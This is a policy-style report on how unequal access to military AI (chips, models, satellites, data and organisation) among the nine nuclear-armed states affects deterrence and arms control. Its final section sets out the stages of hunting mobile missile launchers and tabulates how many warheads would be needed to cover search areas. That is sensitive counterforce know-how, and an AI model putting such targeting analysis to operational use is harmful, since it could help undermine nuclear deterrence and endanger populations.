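# Unequal access to military AI among nuclear-armed states and its consequences for arms control

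## Nuclear deterrence, military AI and the nine nuclear-armed states

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the attack, so a state with few of them relies heavily on keeping them hidden. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, decision support, cyber operations, autonomous weapons or command. It may make nuclear weapons harder to hide, and the nine nuclear-armed states have very unequal access to it.

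Pakistan's position opposite India illustrates the problem. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that Pakistan has 126 land-based launchers for nuclear missiles. Only 24 carry the Shaheen-II, a road-mobile missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres; most of the others carry missiles with a range of less than 1,000 kilometres. In a war, Pakistan would try to keep those 24 launchers moving and concealed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) reports in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* that India was planning a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. It also lists mobile launchers among the targets that machine learning might help an armed force detect and track.

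A satellite plan is some way from a system that can identify one camouflaged vehicle and track it until a missile arrives. But Pakistan's planners cannot inspect India's software, so they have to allow for the chance that it works. If they come to believe that India can find two dozen launchers, they have reason to build more, or to fire sooner in a crisis. The use of AI to find launchers remains a fear, but in May 2025 India did use conventional weapons against Pakistani air and missile bases with assessed nuclear missions, according to Kristensen and Korda. They add that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting below the nuclear level.

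### The nine arsenals

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads would need some preparation before use. The last column also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Deployed | Stored | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
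| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) give the same totals in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a Federation of American Scientists page they have since updated. This is not an independent check, because largely the same people compile both sets of figures. Kristensen and colleagues also warn that most nuclear-armed states reveal almost nothing about their stockpiles, so the figures for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea are especially uncertain. North Korea, for instance, may have enough fissile material for 90 warheads but has probably assembled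 about 60. The rise of roughly 130 stockpiled warheads since January 2025 should also be read with caution, because Russia accounts for 91 of them and that change comes largely from a new assessment of old weapons.

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia and China are the major powers, and the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are the smaller ones. China is in the first group, although its stockpile is about a seventh of Russia's, because that stockpile is growing and China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, also calls the three nuclear "peers", but puts the word in quotation marks.

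Ranking the nine states by military AI would give a different order from ranking them by warheads. Russia has the most warheads, but Perry World House places China alongside the United States as a global leader in AI. Warhead numbers depend heavily on past production of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter, estimates that Russia has about 672 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in or available for weapons, against China's 14, and the Soviet Union stopped making it for weapons in 1988. Military AI depends on current chips, models and sensors, which the nine states possess in very different amounts. It depends at least as much on organisation. Perry World House argues that armed forces gain an advantage from technology more often by working it into training, doctrine and routine than by inventing it. Unlike warheads,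 these factors can't be counted in a single unit, so any AI ranking below the top two rests on judgement.

For that reason, it helps to compare states in pairs. In a pair of nuclear-armed rivals, the leading state has more usable military AI and the lagging state has less, regardless of the size of their arsenals. India may lead Pakistan but lag behind China. Russia may lag behind the United States despite having 4,400 stockpiled warheads.

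### The vocabulary of deterrence

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Britain relies on four submarines for this. At least one is always at sea with about 40 warheads aboard, so Britain could still retaliate if an attacker destroyed every base in the country.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, rather than its cities. Missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads suit this purpose well because, according to Kristensen and Korda, a single one can destroy missiles in up to ten silos. A conventional missile that destroys a mobile launcher, or a cyberattack that stops its command post from sending orders, has the same effect on the owner's ability to retaliate as a nuclear strike.

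Strategic stability usually means that nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first, and SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025) defines it this way. In a wider sense, it also requires that no state gain by racing to build more arms. If one arriving missile can destroy ten in their silos, their owner has a reason to launch them before it lands, and the attacker, knowing this, has a reason to strike first. Russia and the United States have used this reasoning for decades to justify keeping missiles on high alert.

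Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that warn of attack and pass launch orders. China is building up its warning systems. The US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that Chinese infrared satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes, and that large ground radars can then probably corroborate it.

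Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means finding out where an opponent's forces are and what they are doing. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, for example, are investigating whether AI can process sonar data fast enough to improve the tracking of Chinese submarines. ISR sometimes overlaps with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and five of the nine states field missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement".

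### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict grows past a threshold that a party regards as critical, to the point where someone uses a nuclear weapon. SIPRI's June 2025 paper distinguishes three kinds by what the escalating state intended.

In deliberate escalation, a state intends to escalate, perhaps because it believes that a nuclear attack is imminent and wants to destroy the attacker's weapons first, or because it is losing a conventional war and hopes that a nuclear strike will end it on better terms. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but does not foresee the result, probably because it has crossed one of its rival's thresholds. For example, one side might use AI to conduct a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite that supports both conventional and nuclear forces, intending only to blind the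 enemy's army, and the enemy might conclude that its nuclear deterrent is under attack. Accidental escalation results from mistaken or unauthorised action. In a well-known near miss in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning of incoming missiles, judged it false and chose not to report it as an attack.

An AI gap affects accidental, deliberate and inadvertent escalation differently. Accidents can happen without a gap, because even an officer in the best-equipped force may trust wrong output that a machine presents with high confidence, a tendency known as automation bias. The gap matters most for deliberate escalation, since a lagging state that expects to lose its weapons has a motive to use them early. It also matters for inadvertent escalation where a leading state's sensors and conventional weapons reach forces whose nuclear role that state has not understood.

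The danger also depends on a state's nuclear posture. SIPRI argues that errors are most dangerous for states that can launch within minutes of a warning, such as Russia and the United States. It considers them less dangerous for France, which has no such posture, and for China and India, which have typically stored warheads apart from launchers. But according to Kristensen and Korda, US officials believe that China is moving towards launch on warning, which would increase the danger. China reaffirmed in November 2025, however, that it would not use nuclear weapons first.

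### Where AI meets nuclear forces

SIPRI distinguishes three places where armed forces may put AI with consequences for nuclear weapons: inside NC3, in the vehicles that deliver the weapons, and in non-nuclear forces. The particular uses include:

- early warning, and the merging of data from many sensors
- analysis of satellite, radar and sonar data to find launchers, silos, aircraft and submarines
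- decision support, from summaries of a situation to recommended courses of action
- targeting, guidance and navigation of missiles and drones
- missile defence
- attack and defence in cyberspace

The Soviet Union and the United States used rule-based AI, in which programmers write out every rule, in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) during the Cold War. Early-warning systems still use such rules to identify a launch, calculate its path and pass the result to human operators for validation. Machine learning, in which a system derives its own patterns from data, has entered NC3 more recently. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that it is used mainly for support functions such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or crisis decisions. This remains an assumption because every nuclear-armed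 state keeps these systems secret.

Daryl Kimball describes faster movement in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association opinion piece. He writes that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command as well as conventional systems, so that they can process more information more quickly. The two accounts need not conflict, since a tool that sorts warning data serves a support function but also influences what a leader sees. But SIPRI's 2024 survey cites researchers at Russia's defence ministry who regard the opacity and unreliability of then-current models as a major constraint on their use in the Strategic Rocket Forces. Models have improved since then, but relevant data is still scarce because there have been few nuclear crises from which a system could learn.

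Delivery vehicles make a smaller category. Its best-known member is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

The third category, in which AI helps a state's conventional forces threaten another state's nuclear weapons, matters most for unequal rivals. In 2024, the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a system for detecting underwater threats, which they had developed in a year by adding commercial machine learning to existing uncrewed vehicles. SIPRI records that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Those strikes are the clearest observed case of this use, although bombers parked at known airfields and a fixed radar are far easier to find than a missile truck in a forest. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals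 to stay relatively secure in the near term and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable.

Governments' present assurances do not cover all of these categories. Just over half of the nuclear-armed states had stated explicitly by mid-2025 that they intend to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in NC3. Kimball points out that "human in the loop", the usual phrase for such control, has no agreed definition. Even a perfectly defined rule on human control would not restrict the satellites, sonar and drones in the third category.

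### Nuclear arms control in late 2026

The United States and Russia signed New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic arsenals, in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Those inspections stopped with the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. In 2023 both governments also stopped exchanging the data on warheads and launchers that the treaty required. The limits remained in force until the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Each country now depends largely on its own satellites and other intelligence to assess the other's forces, and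 better AI may be an advantage in that work.

Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it received no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, which cites the Russian broadcaster RT. Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. Six months after the limits expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

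The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) remains in force, but its Review Conference ended in May 2026 without consensus on an outcome document. Perry World House notes that the parties failed to agree even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so a successful conference would still have left four of the six smaller nuclear powers outside the treaty. When it published its yearbook two weeks after the conference, SIPRI (2026) concluded that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power.

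In November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won. Such a declaration does not limit any weapons, and the three countries still disagree about who should accept limits. The United States wants China in the next treaty, China objects that its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia insists that talks take account of British and French forces. None of these demands applies to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

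## Unequal chips, models, sensors and capacity to use them

Military AI depends on five layers: computing power, AI models, sensors and satellites, military data, and the organisational capacity to use the other four. No single count can therefore measure it. States can acquire some layers much faster than others. A state can download a capable model in an afternoon, but it needs years to put a fleet of surveillance satellites into orbit.

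In RAND's interview *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), research director Matan Chorev predicts that emerging powers will fall further behind the United States and China because none of them has the combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy needed to develop frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. His forecast is about building models, but a nuclear-armed state that wants to find a rival's submarines or defend its own command network needs to use AI and may not need to build the model itself. How much the gap matters therefore depends on whether the state is held back by its chips, models, sensors or capacity to use them.

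### Computing power

Training an AI model and running it for many users both take large numbers of specialised chips. To compare different makes, analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents". As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and reports that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it can overstate the performance of hardware that is slower in practice than its peak speed suggests.

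The United States has about three-quarters of AI computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset, and China around 15 per cent. Epoch AI's regularly updated page *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

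China's share is the less certain of the two. In Pilz and colleagues' data, it rose from about 20 per cent in early 2019 to about 40 per cent in early 2022 before falling, but they can't tell whether the rise was real or due to thin coverage. The Federal Reserve (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk can only hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

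Either set of figures leaves 10 to 18 per cent for the rest of the world. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, share this with Japan, Germany, the Gulf monarchies and every other country. France was once a leader in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI now describes its role as marginal because large technology companies, most of them American, now dominate the field.

National totals are a poor measure of what an armed force can use, though. Private owners held about 85 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. Many of these systems can be rented through cloud services, so a machine's location does not determine who has access to it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of that year. The share the Pentagon can use depends on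 its contracts with such companies.

China is the only nuclear-armed state with any prospect of challenging the American lead in chips, and it is far from doing so. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the stacked chips that feed data to a processor) that year and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together would give it about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first chip built this way will not arrive until 2030.

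The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, because a hundredfold increase from anything near 4 per cent would put Huawei well ahead of Nvidia, unless the Council starts from a much smaller base. Both agree that domestic production will not close the gap this decade.

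Smuggling has given China more chips than these production figures suggest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the volumes that brokers sell inside China, and the two results overlap substantially. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

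### US chip export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which states may buy the best chips. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says the rule restores licence requirements for countries on the bureau's D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargo) lists. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS fears chips may be diverted to China. *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (Legal 500, 2026) counts about 45 countries in all.

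BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* places Russia and North Korea in all five D groups, China in four, and Pakistan and Israel in three each. India, France and the United Kingdom are in none. Three listings are enough to bring Pakistan and Israel under the licence requirement, although Israel is also in one of the favoured A groups and may qualify for an exemption. Whatever its purpose, American trade law widens the gap between the nuclear rivals India and Pakistan, because an exporter can ship advanced chips to an Indian company without a licence for the destination but needs one to ship the same chips to Pakistan.

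The rule is also meant to stop companies from renting abroad the chips they can't import. Anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold for significant computing power at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If a data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew it would serve such companies. These terms apply to Russian and North Korean companies as well as Chinese ones, but BIS has some discretion because it will judge licence applications case by case.

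The United States has been loosening some restrictions on China while tightening others. In December 2025, President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 for sale there in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. Over the next six months, the Commerce Department approved sales of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing.

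The H200 has about the same peak computing power as the H100. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had some two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so delivery of all 879,000 approved chips would have increased that total by over 40 per cent. However, Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that buyers had received none by May and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s. The effect would have been much larger if Washington had approved everything the companies wanted. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

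### Closed and open models

The November rule contains little about AI models themselves. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of certain model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) but which the government never enforced. As a result, the company that runs a closed model largely decides who may use it.

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. Britain is better placed than most governments to learn what such a model can do. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation on a trading-news site, mentions a joint US-UK assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment found K3 significantly weaker in cyber capabilities than the latest US models, which implies that British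 officials had seen test results for both. A government without such a partnership has to judge a restricted model from what its developer chooses to publish.

Open-weight models do the most to offset these restrictions, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Heffernan cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, that the United States leads China by about 6.5 months overall. That estimate is consistent with the other two, but his article is a secondary source and its figures need checking against the originals.

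The Institute for Progress also explains why the lag in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. It estimates that an American advantage of roughly 16 to 1 in computing power for training would give a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover around half of that lead through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of a better one. US critics accuse Moonshot of distillation and of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand, one of the five countries that BIS has just added to its list. China's embassy calls the charges entirely unfounded.

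Small models narrow the gap further for states with few chips. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4 from the US company xAI. It still performs comparably on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to pruning and careful selection of training data. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 64 gigabytes and fit in one H100's memory. Export controls can keep Pakistan or North Korea from training a frontier model, but are unlikely to stop either from running a model this size.

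How much a few months' lag matters depends on the task. For sorting satellite images, a model that is a few months old is probably good enough, and a lagging state is more likely to lack the images than the model. In cyber operations, a short lead can matter a great deal. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first mover's advantage is "significant but perishable". A state that gets a strong model first can repair its own software before anyone attacks it and plant hidden access in an opponent's systems. Four to seven months is long enough for both. The hidden access may outlast the lead in models, because the opponent still has to find it after catching up.

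### Sensors, satellites and military data

Satellites are easier to count than software because other states can track them in orbit. A state's ability to find mobile launchers depends on how sharp its satellite images are, whether its sensors work through cloud and darkness, and how often its satellites pass over the same spot, since a launcher can move between passes. A state that lags behind needs years to build and launch better satellites, although it can shorten the wait by buying commercial images or relying on an ally's.

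*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a SIPRI survey of open sources, describes a layered Chinese sensor network that includes early-warning satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for spotting stealthy aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles, all of which feed joint command posts. Some of these systems are only alleged to be in development. Saalman also finds indications of AI in the Jilin-1 satellite and the five-satellite Taijing-4 03 constellation. For the United States, she lists sensor pods with AI-driven payloads for the B-52H bomber. India's Rafale fighters carry an AI accelerator from the French company Thales.

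Saalman notes that the United States publishes by far the most about AI and its nuclear forces, with China "a distant second", and that Indian officials are reluctant to discuss the subject. Some of the apparent American lead in her survey may therefore reflect how much the United States publishes. She finds technical, media and industry reports more evenly informative across the three countries than official statements, so she prefers to compare what particular systems do.

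Sensors become much more useful when an armed force has labelled data, such as a sonar recording of an identified submarine or pictures of a launcher under camouflage nets. This layer is the hardest to measure because governments guard such data. Recent fighting gives a rough indication of who has it. Russia has gathered data in Ukraine since 2022, the United States and Israel have done so in operations against Iran, and India and Pakistan had a few days of fighting in which to do so in May 2025. China has not fought a major war since 1979.

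Data from one war may be of little use in another. Drone footage of Ukrainian trenches will not train a Russian system to recognise an American submarine. For nuclear purposes, long-term surveillance of a rival's bases and patrol routes is probably more useful than combat experience against someone else. A lagging state cannot download that kind of data or buy much of it, and it will get little from an ally that watches different targets. An opponent can also attack the data. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* examines how cyber, physical and electromagnetic attacks could disrupt data, algorithms and computing power.

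### Organisational capacity

Perry World House argues that armed forces gain more often from integrating technology than from inventing it. The Atlantic Council likewise expects NATO's edge to come from building AI into the networks that connect the alliance's forces. Perry World House adds that models change quickly but armed forces absorb them slowly, so military capabilities will stay in flux for years rather than months. These are arguments from policy institutes, and neither institute measures absorption. No agreed index of it exists, so outsiders have to look at what armed forces do in operations and how long a new tool takes to reach ordinary units.

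The United States shows that plentiful chips and models do not guarantee quick adoption. In July 2025 Danzig complained that the Pentagon was awake to AI but had yet to "get out of bed". He blamed a rigid structure that gives too little weight to cyber operations and AI. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp report that US forces had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, but that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat". An armed force can therefore adopt AI faster in one branch than in another.

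If Perry World House is right, a surplus of chips gives a leading state only a potential advantage. The state can waste the surplus, as Danzig feared, and a rival that uses modest hardware well may then do better in practice. But once a leading state has retrained its analysts and rewritten its procedures, the resulting lead should last longer than any lead in models, because experienced staff are harder to acquire than models. The leader also comes to depend on its AI systems. The Atlantic Council warns that when such systems become critical to operations, interference with them may impair an alliance's ability to see, decide and act.

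A state that lags in military AI may have only one rival and one or two tasks that matter, such as predicting when that rival's satellites pass overhead. It can organise a small force around those tasks without matching the leader elsewhere. But it may not do this, because governments with little money for chips often have little for training either, and secretive command systems make unfamiliar software hard to test.

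Perry World House's claim describes the more common case, and nuclear weapons are an obvious exception. In 1945 the United States gained a huge advantage from being the only country with the bomb, well before it had worked out a doctrine for using it. A model that could suddenly find exploitable flaws across an opponent's military networks might have a similar effect. The emphasis on organisation is more convincing for the slower work of merging sensor data and tracking vehicles, because many people have to change how they do their jobs before the software is of much use.

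### The nine states by layer

The table combines the layers. "Rest of world" means that a state's computing power is part of the 10 to 18 per cent outside the United States and China. The data column lists recent fighting as a rough indication of what data a state has, because the datasets themselves are not publicly known. A dash means that evidence is missing, not that the state lacks the capability.

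| State | Computing power and access to US chips | AI models | Sensors and satellites | Military data | Organisational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72–75% of world total | Builds frontier models | Early-warning satellites; AI-assisted undersea detection | Iran | Planning and intelligence analysis; nuclear uses a lower priority |
| China | 10–15%, probably a lower bound; licence needed | Months behind; many open models | Early-warning satellites; several types of radar | No major war since 1979 | AI reported in radars, bombers and missiles |
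| Russia | Rest of world; licence needed | Open models | Early-warning radars | Ukraine since 2022 | Defence researchers wary of AI in missile forces |
| United Kingdom | Rest of world; no country licence | Open models; joint testing with the US | Sonar work with Australia and the US | – | – |
| France | Rest of world, marginal; no country licence | Open models | AI hardware for aircraft from Thales | – | – |
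| India | Rest of world; no country licence | Open models | Plan for 50 AI-enabled satellites | Pakistan, May 2025 | AI reported in missile production and warship management |
| Pakistan | Rest of world; licence needed | Open models | – | India, May 2025 | – |
| Israel | Rest of world; licence needed unless exempt | Open models | – | Iran | – |
| North Korea | Rest of world; licence needed | Open models | – | – | – |

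The table has the least information on the smaller powers, and their rivals may know little more. The models column also makes the states look more alike than they are. Every state can download the same model files, but the column does not show whether each state's armed forces have engineers who can adapt them to military work.

### Russia and the states that borrow

Russia has the largest nuclear stockpile in the world but little frontier AI. It belongs to every D group on the American list, and since November the new limit on rented computing power has applied to its companies too. It does have data from years of war and free access to Chinese open models, and these may be enough for battlefield drones.

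Russia's lag is less dangerous to its deterrent than it would be to a small one, because Russia's arsenal is large and varied. The lag is a bigger problem in intelligence work because, without New START's inspections and data exchanges, Moscow must assess American deployments with weaker tools than Washington has to assess Russian ones.

Russia's diplomacy reflects this position. In autumn 2026 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian resolution that calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes its monopolisation by a few companies and states. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, on the Russian technology site CNews (2026). North Korea, the other nuclear-armed state in all five D groups, co-sponsored it. The text expressly excludes military uses, so it would widen Russia's access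 to the technology without restricting its armed forces.

Other states compensate for their limited resources by relying on partners. Britain works with the United States on model testing and sonar, India buys French aircraft with AI hardware on board, and Pakistan can turn to China, its main arms supplier. The United Arab Emirates, which has no nuclear weapons, gets favourable terms from Washington. According to Legal 500, most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will grant, and only approved organisations are exempt.

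A supplier can change such terms quickly. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. The replacement came into force in November 2026 and gave existing data centres 90 days to comply. A nuclear-armed state that built its early warning or submarine tracking on a borrowed model or rented chips could face similar reversals in a crisis, when its interests and the supplier's might diverge.

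Even the leading states depend on others for chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. RAND therefore expects both countries to find it harder than they hoped to turn an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance.

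## How an AI lead could disarm a smaller nuclear force

A leading state could try to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by destroying its weapons before launch, by cutting the communications that carry the launch order, or by shooting down the missiles that escape. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a version of their essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) examine how AI might help with each and expect deterrence between the major powers to hold. They are confident partly because an attacker would have to search whole oceans and much of Russia or China, then destroy hundreds of targets at once. A smaller nuclear power has fewer weapons and often less land in which to hide them, so an AI lead that could not disarm Russia might still disarm Pakistan or North Korea.

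### The hunt for a mobile launcher

Mobile launchers are easy to destroy but hard to find. An attacker first needs a cue about where to look, and must then detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, track it, strike it and assess the result.

The cue may be an intercepted radio message, a convoy leaving a garrison or a report from an agent. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in November 2025, Winter-Levy said that the United States probably already has more such data than its analysts can process. AI can help a great deal because software can compare all of it and quickly rule out most of a country. A crew that keeps its radio off and moves in short bursts under cloud gives the software less data.

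A sensor can detect a mobile launcher only if it covers the right place while the launcher is in the open. Radar satellites work through cloud and in darkness, but they cannot detect a launcher in a tunnel or under a bridge. AI can pick a faint signal out of a cluttered image, but it cannot find a launcher that no sensor recorded, so better software cannot substitute for more sensors at the detection stage.

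Machine learning is well suited to identifying mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, and an attacker can train a classifier on pictures of them and on public information about their weight and speed. But a clean launcher on parade looks different from a muddy one under a net, and launchers are very rare among ordinary traffic. Suppose that software checks 10,000 large vehicles, of which 24 are launchers, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of the launchers and 99 per cent of the other vehicles. It will flag about 24 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks, so about four in five alarms will be false. Decoys increase the share of false alarms.

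An attacker that has identified a truck-mounted launcher must then track it. Software can predict the truck's likely route from a road map and pass the search from one sensor to the next, but the attacker still needs a new sighting before the truck has gone far.

The strike depends mainly on the missile. AI can help a weapon recognise its target in the last seconds, but does little to shorten the flight. Afterwards, the attacker must check whether it hit a launcher, a decoy or an empty road. Software can compare images from before and after the strike, provided that a sensor is overhead and smoke or dust does not block its view. If the attacker missed, the launcher's crew may fire before the attacker can strike again.

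Lalwani pointed out in the interview that an attacker would have to find all of the launchers deep inside enemy territory and destroy them within minutes or hours of one another, while also attacking the rest of the country's nuclear forces.

### Time between looks

A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could, after an hour, be anywhere within 40 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, it could be anywhere within only 3.3 kilometres, an area of about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time elapsed.

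The unclassified models that Winter-Levy described mostly assume that the attacker bombards the whole search area with nuclear warheads. The last column below shows how many warheads that would take if each one disabled every launcher within three kilometres, a radius used only for illustration. The numbers are minimums because circles have to overlap to cover an area without gaps.

| Time since last look | What takes about that long | Distance driven | Search area | Warheads needed |
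|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Very frequent surveillance | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 2 |
| 10 minutes | Fast submarine-launched missile, 2,000 km | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |
| 24 minutes | Assumed gap between satellite passes | 16 km | 800 sq km | 29 |
| 30 minutes | Flight of an intercontinental missile | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 45 |
| 60 minutes | Slow analysis of an image | 40 km | 5,030 sq km | 178 |

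The ten-minute flight time comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) and requires a flatter trajectory than usual. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes analysts who presume that satellites would pass over roads every 24 minutes, and who think this would allow real-time tracking if drones and other sensors filled the gaps. Satellites alone would not be enough, because a launcher could be anywhere within an area of 800 square kilometres by the next pass.

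The area an attacker must search depends on the total delay between taking the image and the missile's arrival. If analysts take an hour to find a launcher in an image and the missile then flies for half an hour, the search area reaches about 11,300 square kilometres. Software that finds the launcher in one minute cuts this to about 1,340 square kilometres. Nearly all of the remaining delay is the missile's flight time, which faster software cannot reduce.

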